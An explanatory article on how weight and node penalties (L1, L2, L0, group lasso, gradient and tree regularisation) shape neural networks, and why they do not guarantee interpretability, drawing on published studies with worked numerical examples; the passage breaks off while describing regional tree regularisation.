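# Edge and node regularisation in neural networks, and why it does not guarantee interpretability

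## Networks, penalties and what counts as interpretable

In machine learning, regularisation means adding a term to a model's training objective that penalises some property of the model, such as large weights. It is usually meant to improve predictions on data the model was not trained on. In a neural network, the penalty can apply to single connections between units (the network's edges) or to whole units (its nodes). Engineers adopted such penalties to make networks more accurate and reduce the computation needed to run them. Fewer or weaker connections also tend to make a network's computation simpler, which ought to make it easier to understand. Sometimes it does, but Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Beyond Sparsity* that this is not guaranteed.

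### A network as a graph

A neural network is a graph. Its nodes hold numbers, and its edges carry those numbers from one node to the next. Each edge has a weight, which multiplies whatever passes along it. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden nodes, h₁ and h₂, and one output. Each hidden node adds up what arrives and replaces a negative total by zero, a rule known as ReLU:

h₁ = max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂)

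h₂ = max(0, 0.6x₁ − 0.8x₂)

output = 2h₁ − h₂

This network has five nodes and six edges. For the input (1, 0.5), h₁ is 5, h₂ is 0.2, and the output is 9.8. Suppose we classify an input as "yes" when the output exceeds 5 and "no" otherwise. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the classification changes. Here it is a line that bends once, where h₂ switches on. Without h₂, the line would be straight.

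Training is a search for weights that keep the prediction loss small, the loss being a number that measures how far the predictions lie from the right answers. Regularisation changes what the search minimises:

objective = prediction loss + λ × penalty(weights)

The regularisation strength, λ, sets the weight of the penalty relative to prediction error. At λ = 0 there is no penalty. In *Adaptive Norm-Based Regularization for Neural Networks*, Qasim and Javed (2026) describe the common way to choose λ, which is to try several values and keep the one that predicts best on held-out data. So people ordinarily choose λ for accuracy, without considering readability. Qasim and Javed also note that the penalty usually leaves out the constants, or biases, that most networks add at each node (the small network above has none).

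### Four penalties

Most research on edge and node regularisation concerns four penalties. Each entry ends with the penalty's value for the small network.

- The L2 penalty, or weight decay, is the sum of squared weights, Σw². It shrinks every weight in proportion to its size and rarely makes one exactly zero. (31)
- The L1 penalty is the sum of absolute weights, Σ|w|. It takes the same amount off every weight, so small weights reach zero. (11.4)
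- The L0 penalty is the number of weights that differ from zero. It removes weights and leaves the survivors at full size. (6)
- The group lasso is the sum, over nodes, of the length of each node's weight vector, Σ‖w‖, where the length is the square root of the node's summed squared weights. It drives all of a node's weights to zero together. (5 + 1 = 6, counting the weights that enter h₁ and h₂)

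A single training step shows how L2 and L1 differ. Each step moves the weights down the slope of the objective by a distance that depends on the step size. If the step size times λ is 0.01 and we ignore the prediction loss, the L2 penalty takes 2% off every weight, so 4 becomes 3.92 and 0.6 becomes 0.588. The L1 penalty takes 0.01 off each, so 4 becomes 3.99 and 0.6 becomes 0.59. As a weight approaches zero, the L2 reduction shrinks, while the L1 reduction stays constant until the weight reaches zero.

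The L0 penalty is the most direct way to encourage few edges, but it is also the hardest to use. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, give two reasons. The count of nonzero weights jumps when a weight reaches zero and is flat everywhere else, so training has no slope to follow. Also, a network with n weights has 2ⁿ patterns of present and absent edges, which is 64 for the small network and too many to search in a real one. They therefore attach a random on-off gate to each weight and penalise the probability that the gate is open, which does have a slope. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead impose a hard limit by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the others to zero.

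*Automatic Node Selection for Deep Neural Networks using Group Lasso Regularization* (Ochiai, Matsuda and colleagues, 2016) shows that group lasso, which acts on whole nodes, shortens a node's weight vector by the same amount at each step, whatever the vector's length. In the small network, the incoming weights of h₂ are (0.6, −0.8), a vector of length 1, and those of h₁ are (3, 4), a vector of length 5. If each step shortens both vectors by 0.01, h₂ disappears first, losing both its incoming edges at once, unless the prediction loss counteracts the penalty. *Layerwise Decoupling for Stable Structured Sparsification of Fully Connected Layers* (Kulick, Petrosyan and Tang, 2026) groups a node's outgoing weights instead.

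Kulick and colleagues also show that the group lasso on outgoing weights can fall without changing what a ReLU network computes. Doubling the weights entering h₂ and halving the weight leaving it keeps the outputs the same but lowers the penalty from 3 to 2.5. They prevent this by holding each hidden node's incoming weight vector at length one. Even with this constraint, a lower penalty is weak evidence of a simpler function, because these penalties measure weights and many different sets of weights compute the same function.

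### The remark about guarantees

Wu and colleagues discuss this in a few sentences in the related-work paragraph of their introduction. They observe that edge and node regularisation is commonly used to improve prediction accuracy. They add that such regularisers "all smooth or simplify decision boundaries", which can make a model more interpretable but is not guaranteed to. They offer no theorem or proof for this. They also use the remark to motivate their own proposal, a penalty on how long a decision tree must be to imitate the network, which they compare with L1 and L2 in their experiments.

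Neither of the two methods cited for edge and node regularisation was designed to make networks interpretable, so any gain in interpretability would be incidental. In *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, Drucker and Le Cun (1992) penalised changes in the output caused by small changes in the input, to improve the network's performance on test data. This penalises sensitivity and affects the edges only indirectly. Ochiai and colleagues wanted a speech recogniser with fewer nodes and no loss of accuracy.

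The remark contains two claims of very different strength. The stronger is that all these penalties smooth or simplify the boundary, and one penalty that leaves a boundary as jagged as before would refute it. One network that a penalty simplified without making it any clearer would be enough to establish the weaker claim, that the penalties do not guarantee interpretability. Someone choosing a training method would also want to know how often penalties do help, which the weaker claim does not cover. No single figure can answer that, because researchers measure interpretability in several ways.

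### Four yardsticks

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argued that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas, and *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) still found no consensus on a definition. Four measures matter most for judging penalties: whether a person can work through the model by hand, how small a part of it produces a given behaviour, whether each unit has one meaning, and how people perform when they use the model.

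A model has what Lipton calls simulatability if a person can take the input and the weights and "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". The small network easily meets this definition because it needs only six multiplications, three additions and two comparisons with zero. Wu and colleagues adopt the definition and observe that a network with a few dozen units already has too many connections to meet it. The 2026 study *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* still applies essentially the same test.

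Lipton conceded that "reasonable" is subjective, but thought human mental capacity limited enough to keep the ambiguity within a few orders of magnitude. He also noted that simulatability can depend on the size of the whole model or on the length of the computation for a single prediction. A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a chain of yes-or-no tests, may contain thousands of tests but need only ten for any one prediction, so it is simulatable only in the second sense. Zhang and colleagues reject the requirement altogether. Under their definition, a deep decision tree is interpretable, and so is the source code of the Linux operating system, because every part has an explanation in understandable terms even if nobody could run it in their head.

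Circuit size is a suitable measure for networks that are far too big to simulate. A circuit is a subset of nodes and edges that is enough to produce one behaviour when the rest of the network is switched off, or ablated. To ablate a node, the researcher replaces its value with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and sees what changes. Setting h₂ to zero in the small network changes the output for (1, 0.5) from 9.8 to 10, and the answer is still "yes". If the answer stayed the same for every input of interest, h₁ and its three edges would be the circuit. A stricter check is to ablate only the circuit and see whether the behaviour disappears.

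Gao and colleagues measure interpretability mainly by the number of edges in the circuit, averaged over a set of simple programming tasks. This number depends on how much error the researcher will accept, since a more accurate circuit needs more edges. They call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", and they then read several circuits by hand. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that a circuit may capture only part of what the model computes.

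A small circuit is of limited use if its nodes have no clear meaning, so researchers also study single units. A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the unit's value changes the model's behaviour on each of those things. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by spreading them over overlapping sets of units. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a dog's snout. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in a small network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features occurred often, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.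 Barez and colleagues write that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models.

The standard tool for separating such mixtures is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a model's activations (the numbers its nodes hold) as a few active features from a large list. The features have clearer meanings, but the list is usually several times longer than the layer it describes. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines whether edges also have single meanings, looking at individual weights, and notes that this is difficult because the same weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

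The nodes in a small circuit do not always have a single meaning. Gao and colleagues studied a compact circuit that closes quotation marks in computer code. When they checked its nodes against the whole range of training text, only some kept a single meaning.

Researchers can assess simulatability, circuit size and single meanings without checking whether anyone benefits. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, wanted researchers to check that first. In their view, the best evidence comes from experts doing their real work with the model, and the next best from lay people doing a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output. Formal stand-ins such as sparsity are most appropriate after someone has validated them with people. Doshi-Velez also co-wrote *Beyond Sparsity*, and its remark that edge and node regularisation does not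 guarantee interpretability fits this view, because a count of zero weights is a stand-in that needs validating.

Tests with people can contradict intuition. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight features of each apartment, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. The predictions were identical for everyone, so any difference between groups came from how the model was presented.

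Participants who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were the best at guessing what it would predict. By Lipton's standard, simplicity and openness had made the model more interpretable. Yet these participants followed the model's predictions no more closely than the others did, although the predictions were more accurate than their own. The model priced the last two apartments in the test, which had more bathrooms than bedrooms, much too high, and participants who could see the coefficients were less likely to correct the mistake than those who could not.

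The researchers suspected information overload. A later experiment supports this, because the gap almost disappeared when participants read a note that these apartments were unusual. Asking people for their own estimate before they saw the model also seemed to help. These findings cover only lay people and linear models with at most eight inputs, but there is little reason to expect less overload with a neural network, even after a penalty has removed most of its edges.

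## How weight penalties smooth the function a network computes

Weight decay penalises a network's weights, while the remark by Wu and colleagues concerns the shape of the function the network computes. For a small class of networks, mathematicians have worked out exactly how the penalty relates to that shape. The argument starts with a single hidden unit.

### The cost of one unit

In a network with one input, x, a hidden unit adds a·relu(wx + b) to the output, where w is the incoming weight, b the bias and a the outgoing weight. This contribution is zero on one side of x = −b/w and a straight line of slope aw on the other.

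The rescaling that lowered the group lasso penalty can also lower the L2 penalty. Multiplying w and b by a positive number c and dividing a by c leaves the output unchanged, because relu(cz) equals c·relu(z). The squared weights add up to 68 with w = 2 and a = 8, 32 with w = 4 and a = 4, and 68 again with w = 8 and a = 2, although the slope is 16 in all three cases. For a given slope, the sum is smallest when |a| = |w|, because a² + w² exceeds 2|a||w| by (|a| − |w|)², which is zero only when the two are equal. Rescaling towards this balance lowers the penalty without changing the prediction loss, so it lowers the whole objective.

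Once the weights balance, the unit's penalty is 2|a||w|. Halving the unit's contribution to the output therefore halves its penalty, just as halving a single weight halves its L1 penalty. More generally, Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019) prove in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* that minimising half the sum of squared weights over both layers is equivalent to fixing every unit's incoming weight vector at length one and minimising the sum of the absolute outgoing weights. So although an L2 penalty rarely removes an isolated weight, minimising the loss and penalty together can leave entire units contributing nothing.

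### From weights to curvature

The product |a||w| is also the amount by which the slope changes at the unit's bend. If the weights balance and no two units cancel each other, half the L2 penalty equals the total change in slope across the function. In calculus, this total is the integral of |f''|, where f'' is the rate at which the slope changes and each sharp corner contributes the size of its jump in slope.

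Savarese and colleagues proved this for networks with one input, one hidden layer of unlimited width and no penalty on the biases. The lowest cost at which such a network can compute a function f is

cost(f) = max( ∫|f''(x)| dx, |f'(−∞) + f'(+∞)| )

where cost means half the sum of squared weights, and f'(−∞) and f'(+∞) are the slopes at the far left and far right. The second term covers functions that tilt without bending. A straight line of slope 3 has no curvature, but a ReLU network needs two units to draw it, one for each direction, and they cost 6 together.

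A ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over an interval of width 1, and is flat on either side, has a penalty of 2, because its slope goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0. If the same rise takes place over a width of 0.1, the slope has to reach 10 and the penalty is 20. A vertical step would have an infinite penalty. The network can still learn a steep ramp, but only where the steepness reduces the prediction loss by more than λ times the extra penalty. In this sense, small weights mean gentle functions. Wiggles also increase the penalty. A curve that turns steadily from slope −1 to slope 1 has a penalty of 2, while a zigzag that switches between those slopes ten times has a penalty of 20.

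Real networks have many inputs, and *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Soudry and Srebro, 2019) extends the result to that case. The penalty still depends on the function's derivatives, but through the Radon transform, which gives the function's integral over each flat slice of the input space. Adding up the size of the second derivatives over the whole space, the obvious generalisation, does not give the same penalty. Savarese and colleagues had already found a bump-shaped function for which that sum, suitably normalised, is zero but the weight penalty is not.

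There is much less evidence for deeper networks. Savarese and colleagues give one example, which they call anecdotal. They trained networks with two, three and four hidden layers on the same ten points, and each network learned a function that minimises the one-layer cost.

### Smooth functions with many pieces

The L2 penalty depends on the total change in slope, regardless of how many bends produce it. One bend that changes the slope by 2 incurs a penalty of 2, and so do twenty bends that each change it by 0.1 in the same direction. The first function has two straight pieces, and a person can evaluate it with one comparison and one short formula. The second has 21 pieces. The penalty therefore encourages smoother functions, but not functions with fewer pieces.

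Savarese and colleagues observed this when they trained networks of 20 and 100 hidden units on the ten points, using a very small λ of 0.00001. The lowest possible penalty for an exact fit is 4.35, which joining the points with straight lines achieves. Both networks achieved it too, but with different functions, and in one stretch the slope changed gradually where the joined lines turn a corner. Some optimal function always has at most one more linear piece than there are data points, but the penalty does not favour it over other optimal functions.

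So weight penalties do smooth the functions these networks compute, but whether they also simplify those functions depends on how one measures simplicity.

### Including the biases in the penalty

The usual choice to leave biases out of the penalty seems minor, but it affects the number of pieces. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, studied the same one-input networks with the biases included. To keep the formula clean, they let the network add a straight line at no charge. The cost becomes

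∫√(1 + x²) |f''(x)| dx

The new factor comes from the bias. A unit with incoming weight w that bends at x = t has bias b = −wt, so its weight and bias together form a vector of length |w|√(1 + t²). The penalty for a bend at x = 0 is the same as before, while the penalty for an equal bend at x = 3 is about 3.2 times as large.

Penalising biases favours merging bends. Suppose there are no data points between x = 0 and x = 2. A function could change its slope by 2 at x = 1, or by 1 at x = 0 and by 1 again at x = 2. The two versions agree everywhere outside the gap, so they fit the data equally well. Without a penalty on biases, the total penalty is 2 for both. With it, the total is 2√2 (about 2.83) for the single bend and 1 + √5 (about 3.24) for the pair. Because √(1 + x²) curves upwards, replacing two bends in the same direction with one at their weighted average position always lowers the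 penalty.

Boursier and Flammarion proved that only one function fits the data exactly with the lowest penalty, and that it has fewer bends than there are data points. Often no other exact fit has fewer bends. They guarantee this when the line joining the data points never curves the same way through six or more consecutive points. Data from a quadratic curve can break this condition, and Boursier and Flammarion give a counterexample in which the lowest-penalty fit has more bends than necessary. The corresponding result for two-class classification needs no such condition, but it too covers only functions of one input.

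Boursier and Flammarion also trained networks of 200 hidden units with λ = 0.001. When the biases were penalised, the learned function had two bends, the fewest that could fit the data. When they were not, the bends were scattered, with the function curving almost smoothly in one region and having an extra corner at x = 0. The difference disappeared when training started from small weights. They attribute this to the training algorithm, whose updates treat biases and weights alike. Whether the biases are penalised may therefore matter less in practice than in theory.

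Even then, a simple function does not guarantee a simple graph. Boursier and Flammarion point out that many units can remain active and all bend at the same few places. Someone inspecting such a network edge by edge could face 200 units that together compute a function two units could compute.

### Penalising sensitivity to the input

Double backpropagation, the sensitivity penalty of Drucker and Le Cun, changes the objective to

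objective = prediction loss + λ‖∇ₓ loss‖²

The input gradient, ∇ₓ loss, lists how much the loss would change if each input changed slightly. Ordinary backpropagation works backwards from the output to find how the loss depends on every weight. Double backpropagation first continues this calculation back to the inputs, squares the result and adds it to the loss, then differentiates the total with respect to the weights. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, found that this slightly more than doubled the training time per batch.

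For the single unit above, the slope with respect to the input is aw when the unit is on and zero when it is off. Rescaling the weights leaves that slope unchanged, so a gradient penalty, unlike weight decay, depends only on the function. In a linear model the slope is the weight vector, so *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) describes weight decay as the linear counterpart of a gradient penalty.

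In networks with hidden layers, weight decay limits how much the function's slope changes anywhere, whereas double backpropagation limits the slope itself, but only at the training examples. So a steep ramp between training examples adds nothing to the gradient penalty.

### Whether smoother gradients are easier to read

Researchers also use input gradients to explain a network's output. For an image classifier, the gradient indicates how much the score for a class would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and researchers display it as a picture called a saliency map. In ordinary networks the map is mostly speckle. A common remedy is to average the gradients of many noisy copies of the image. Ross and Doshi-Velez objected that averaging may hide sensitivity the model really has, and proposed training the model to have smoother gradients instead.

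They tested the idea on small convolutional networks that classified handwritten digits, house numbers and letters. In a pilot experiment, 11 people each looked at 30 images of digits. An attack had used a model's gradients to alter each image until the model misclassified it as a chosen target digit. The attacked models were an ordinary network, one trained with a gradient penalty, and one trained by distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier copy. Participants didn't know the original digit and gave the two labels they found most plausible.

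If a model's gradients follow the real shape of digits, the attack should turn one digit into something that looks like another. This happened to some extent on handwritten digits, where participants chose the target as the most plausible label for 16.4% of the images from the penalised network and 2.0% of those from the ordinary one. Ross and Doshi-Velez also counted how often the model's mistake was "reasonable". The rate was 41.8% for the penalised network and 26.0% for the ordinary one on handwritten digits, and 81.5% and 63.3% on house numbers. The p-values for these two differences were 0.07 and 0.08, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. The definition was also generous, since a mistake counted as reasonable if the participant could not recognise any digit.

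The participants judged altered images, not saliency maps. Ross and Doshi-Velez compared the maps by eye and thought the penalised networks' maps were smoother and more intuitive, but wrote that they "cannot make any quantitative claims".

Srinivas and colleagues later evaluated the maps quantitatively. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with gradient penalties of increasing strength λ. Using a similarity score designed to match human perception, they compared each network's gradients with those from a diffusion model, an image generator that can estimate which changes would make a picture more typical of its class. Similarity rose with λ, peaked at an intermediate value and then fell, and accuracy dropped steeply as the penalty became excessive.

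They argue that the penalty flattens the function in every direction, while the prediction loss counteracts this only in the directions in which real images vary. A moderate penalty therefore mainly removes sensitivity to unnatural changes, such as speckle, and the remaining sensitivity follows the content of the picture. A stronger penalty also flattens the function in directions that the network needs. They add that if every part of an image carries information about its class, even an ideal classifier's gradient will highlight the whole image, whatever the value of λ.

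Other ways of limiting sensitivity have similar effects. One is adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs altered to cause errors. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) reports that the gradients of such networks separate informative pixels from uninformative ones considerably better than those of standard networks. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, studied networks whose output can never change faster than their input. These networks' saliency maps concentrated on the essential parts of the image and agreed well with human explanations.

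Curvature explains part of this, because the gradients at two nearby inputs differ only if the function bends between them. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) proves that a model with less curvature has more stable gradients. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive a bound for a single unit with a smooth activation function H:

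change in gradient ≤ max|H''| × ‖w‖² × distance between the inputs

Halving the weight vector cuts this bound to a quarter, so weight decay can directly make explanations steadier. But the bound doesn't help with ReLU, because its slope jumps at zero. However small the weights are, crossing a bend changes the gradient by the full jump in slope there, even if the step is arbitrarily short.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, trained networks with a rounded version of ReLU that has no corner. On a set of ordinary photographs, this cut their measure of fine-grained variation in the plain gradient map by about half, with no smoothing after training. When they trained networks to completion, the smoother ones were less accurate.

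Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate saliency maps from three kinds of network: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and one with both adversarial training and a blurring step inside the network. Each student rated 60 maps on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which network had produced them, and later picked the clearest of three maps side by side.

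| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Gives enough information | Trust in the classification | Picked as clearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.9% | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 80.5% | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with blurring | 80.8% | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

The students clearly preferred the cleaner maps, though even the best ratings were only slightly above the middle of the scale. The trust ratings are less reassuring, because they rose by a full point for networks that make about twice as many mistakes on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Adversarial training also made the maps less stable in one respect, since they could change noticeably when the network's outputs barely changed. Blurring only partly reversed this.

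None of these three networks isolates the effect of weight decay, and the students gave opinions without having to use the maps for a task. The benefits are much less consistent when people have a task. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found that the maps more often had no effect on performance than improved it, and that some made it worse. The maps also led people to assume the AI was right and agree with it even when it was wrong.

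## Whether a smoother decision boundary is easier to step through

Suppose a classifier labels a point in the unit square "yes" if it lies above the diagonal from the bottom-left corner to the top-right. The boundary is a straight line, so it is perfectly smooth, and a person can apply the rule by checking whether y is greater than x. An ordinary decision tree cannot make that comparison, because each of its tests compares a single input with a fixed number. Each test therefore cuts the square parallel to one of its sides, so the tree can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase.

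Suppose the staircase has k equal steps, each crossing the diagonal at its middle. Each step misclassifies two small triangles with a combined area of 1/(4k²), so the whole staircase misclassifies 1/(4k) of the square. Reducing the error to 1% takes 25 steps. A decision tree can represent them with 49 tests (decision nodes), 24 on x to find the right step and 25 on y, one for the height of each step. But a single prediction uses only about six of these tests, because each test on x rules out roughly half of the remaining steps.

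Even the number of tests per prediction depends on which tree we choose. With 32 steps, a tree of the same design has 63 tests and uses six per prediction. Another tree can produce exactly the same staircase by first testing whether x is below 0.5 and then whether y is. These two tests determine the class for half of the square. The other half consists of two smaller squares crossed by the diagonal, where the tree repeats the procedure. This tree has 125 tests, but if the points are spread evenly it averages 3.9 per prediction, and the average stays below four however fine the steps become.

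### Penalising the length of the path

Wu and colleagues call their penalty tree regularisation. It charges the network for average path length, the mean number of tests per prediction in a decision tree that imitates the network. To calculate it for a given set of weights, they

1. run the network on a fixed set of training inputs and record its yes-or-no answers;
2. grow a decision tree that reproduces these answers, whether or not they are correct;
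3. on most tasks, prune branches that do not help on separate validation data;
4. count the tests each input passes through and take the mean.

This mean replaces the L1 or L2 penalty in the training objective. Wu and colleagues preferred it to the total number of tests because a good tree might handle most cases quickly and need long chains of tests only for a few outliers. Counting every test would penalise such a tree heavily, although most of its predictions are easy to follow.

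Average path length, like the L0 penalty, has no slope that training can use, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the tree unchanged and occasionally changes its shape abruptly. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second, much smaller network, the surrogate, to predict the path length from the weights. Because the surrogate is smooth, ordinary training can use its slope to adjust the main network's weights and lower the predicted path length.

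The surrogate is hard to train. It takes every weight of the main network as input, and the largest network in their sepsis experiments had 41,400 weights. On real data, they typically trained the surrogate on 100 examples, each pairing a network's weights with its true path length. They took examples from recent training steps, and added random weight vectors and the weights of networks trained without a penalty. Because the main network's weights keep changing, they discarded old examples and retrained the surrogate at intervals. A surrogate with 25 hidden nodes tracked the true path length well, while one with 100 predicted it extremely well for a few steps and then quickly got worse.

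On the speech data, an epoch (one pass through the training examples) took 3,977 seconds with the tree penalty and 2,116 with L2. Retraining the surrogate once every 25 epochs reduced the average to 2,191 seconds.

### Tree penalties against L1 and L2

In their first experiment, Wu and colleagues scattered 500 points over the unit square and labelled those above a parabola as positive. To encourage overfitting, they flipped 10% of the labels in a band around the curve and used a network with hidden layers of 100, 100 and 10 nodes, far more than the task needs. They held out 30% of the points for testing and trained the network with L1, L2 and tree penalties over a wide range of strengths.

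They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a network scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. At path lengths below five, the tree-regularised networks had the highest AUC. No strength of L1 or L2 produced both a short tree and good predictions, because a strong penalty of either kind straightened the boundary until it no longer followed the parabola.

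The penalties also produced boundaries of different shapes: rounded with L2, sharper-cornered with L1, and made of horizontal and vertical segments with the tree penalty. The geometry of the penalties helps to explain this. Rotating a weight vector leaves the sum of its squares unchanged, so L2 penalises a slanted boundary and a vertical one equally. L1 penalises the slanted one somewhat more, since a weight vector of length 1 has a penalty of 1 if it lies along a single input and 1.41 if it is split equally between two. The difference is much larger for a decision tree, which needs one test for a vertical line and a whole staircase of tests for a diagonal.

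The second experiment used artificial sequences labelled by a known rule. There were 100 sequences of 50 time steps, and each step had 14 features that were either on or off. Seven features came from a "signal" process that moved between five hidden states, and the other seven were noise. The correct label was positive only when the signal process was in its first state and the first feature was on. For this task and the tasks with real data, Wu and colleagues used a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries numbers from each step to the next.

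With the tree penalty, the network reached an AUC of about 0.9 at an average path length of 10. With L1 or L2, it needed a path length above 25 to do as well. However, the results were sensitive to λ. In a network with 20 hidden nodes, λ = 7,000 gave an AUC of 0.944 at a path length of 22.5, λ = 9,000 gave 0.906 at 9.1, and λ = 10,000 gave 0.828 at 3.4.

One of the resulting trees had only three tests and predicted a positive label when the first and fourth features were on and the fifth was off. Wu and colleagues describe this as consistent with the true rule, and the tree did use relevant features and leave out the noise. But the fourth feature is on only half the time in the first hidden state, so the tree misses about half of the actual positives. A person could follow this tree in seconds and still learn a rule that is only partly right.

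The real data covered intensive-care patients with sepsis, patients with HIV, and recordings of English speech in which the network had to detect "stop" consonants such as b and g. On all three datasets, the tree penalty outperformed L1 and L2 at the shorter path lengths.

| Task | Data | Path length | AUC advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis outcomes | 11,786 patients | 2–10 | 0.05–0.10 |
| HIV: low count of CD4 immune cells | 53,236 patients | 10–15 | 0.03–0.15 |
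| HIV: not taking drugs as prescribed | same patients | 19–25 | 0.03–0.05 |
| Stop consonants | 6,303 sentences | 20–30 | 0.05–0.10 |

Wu and colleagues also tried the elastic net, which combines an L1 and an L2 penalty. They report that it followed the same trend as either penalty alone, with no visible difference, but they did not publish the results. If the finding holds, combining the two penalties does not solve the problem.

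These comparisons support the remark that edge regularisation does not guarantee interpretability, at least when interpretability means a short imitating tree. They are weaker evidence that the tree penalty is the best way to get such a tree. The appendix of Wu and colleagues lists many other models trained on the sepsis data, including some very simple ones. The table below gives the AUC for predicting whether a patient was on a ventilator, and the trees' path lengths summed over all five outcomes.

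| Model | AUC for ventilation | Total path length |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hidden nodes, no penalty | 0.878 | 94.2 |
| 100 hidden nodes, tree penalty, λ = 300 | 0.868 | 54.2 |
| 100 hidden nodes, tree penalty, λ = 2,000 | 0.834 | 48.2 |
| 100 hidden nodes, tree penalty, λ = 5,000 | 0.675 | 26.1 |
| 100 hidden nodes, tree penalty, λ = 8,000 | 0.503 | 13.4 |
| 5 hidden nodes, no penalty | 0.880 | 45.4 |
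| Decision tree trained on the data | 0.851 | 76.2 |
| Logistic regression | 0.824 | 32.5 |

A moderate penalty shortened the path by more than 40% with little loss of accuracy, but the strongest penalty reduced accuracy to chance level. The network with five hidden nodes and no penalty had a shorter total path than the large network at λ = 2,000, and it was more accurate on all five outcomes. Here, starting with fewer nodes worked at least as well as penalising the tree. On the HIV data, however, a network with five hidden nodes had longer trees than the large network at λ = 300 and was less accurate on three of the four outcomes listed.

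Logistic regression, which adds up the weighted inputs without any hidden nodes, had shorter trees than the network at λ = 2,000, and its AUC was only 0.01 lower. A tree is hardly necessary here, since a person can work through the model's 35 multiplications for each outcome directly.

### What path length misses

Wu and colleagues compared the three penalties using average path length as the measure of simplicity. Only tree regularisation was designed to reduce it, so L1 and L2 were likely to do worse. The result is still informative, because weight penalties could have shortened the trees as a side effect, and they did so only by reducing accuracy. But it cannot establish that tree-regularised networks are easier to understand in any other sense.

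The diagonal is one case where path length does not reflect human effort, and a hybrid model in the same study is another. Wu and colleagues combined a recurrent network with a hidden Markov model, an older kind of model that assigns each time step to one of a fixed number of states, and let the network correct the older model's predictions. For ventilation, the hybrid reached an AUC of 0.88 with a path length of 28, where the network alone needed 60. However, the tree imitated only the network's part of the prediction, so the path length left out the effort of following the hidden Markov model. At the strongest penalty, the path length on the sepsis data was zero and the AUC for ventilation was still 0.826, because the hidden Markov model, with its 50 states, was making all the predictions.

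A tree also only approximates the network. Wu and colleagues measured its fidelity, the share of test cases in which the tree and the network give the same answer. Fidelity ranged from 81% to 93% across 12 prediction tasks. High fidelity is easier to reach when one class is much more common than the other. In the network behind the published ventilation tree, 85% of the predictions on the training data fell in one class, so a tree that always predicted that class would have agreed with the network 85% of the time. The reported fidelity for ventilation was 90%, though it was measured on test data and with a smaller network.

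Comments from clinicians are the only evidence from human readers in the 2018 study. An expert in sepsis treatment said the trees helped him understand what the models might be doing and decide whether to trust them. The ventilation tree made sense to him because its tests used oxygen supply, breathing rate, carbon dioxide and blood oxygen, all of which reflect how well a patient is breathing. The tree for death in hospital was stranger, because it predicted high mortality for some young patients with no organ failure and low mortality for others who had it.

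The strange rule prompted useful hypotheses about variables missing from the data, and Wu and colleagues argue that a list of influential inputs would not have revealed it. But fidelity was lowest for this outcome, at 81%, so the rule might come from the tree rather than the network, and the expert could not have told which from the tree alone. Clinicians who worked on the HIV data likewise confirmed that the tree for missed medication used sensible predictors, such as the number of earlier treatments.

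The clinicians' comments show that experts can read these trees and question them. But Wu and colleagues did not run a controlled study in 2018. They did not have a comparison group work with trees from L1 or L2 networks, or measure how quickly or accurately people could predict the models' outputs. Their work therefore does not show whether halving the path length makes a network twice as easy to use, or makes any difference once the tree is short enough.

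### A separate tree for each region

A single tree may be too crude for some problems. Doctors do not expect the same rules to apply to surgical and cardiac patients, for example, and a tree that covers both may be long, or short but inaccurate. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) therefore divides the inputs into regions that people would recognise and fits a separate tree to the network's predictions in each.

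The first version of the penalty added up the path lengths of all the regions. Training could then lower the total by giving everyone in a simple region the same prediction, while a complicated region stayed complicated. The second version penalised only the region with the longest average path. This kept every region reasonably simple, but training took nine times as many epochs, apparently because two regions kept alternating as the most complex. The final version penalises the few most complex regions at once, which removed the delay.

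They demonstrated the method on five rectangles side by side, some shifted up and some down, with 250 noisy training points. Path length here is averaged over the five regions.

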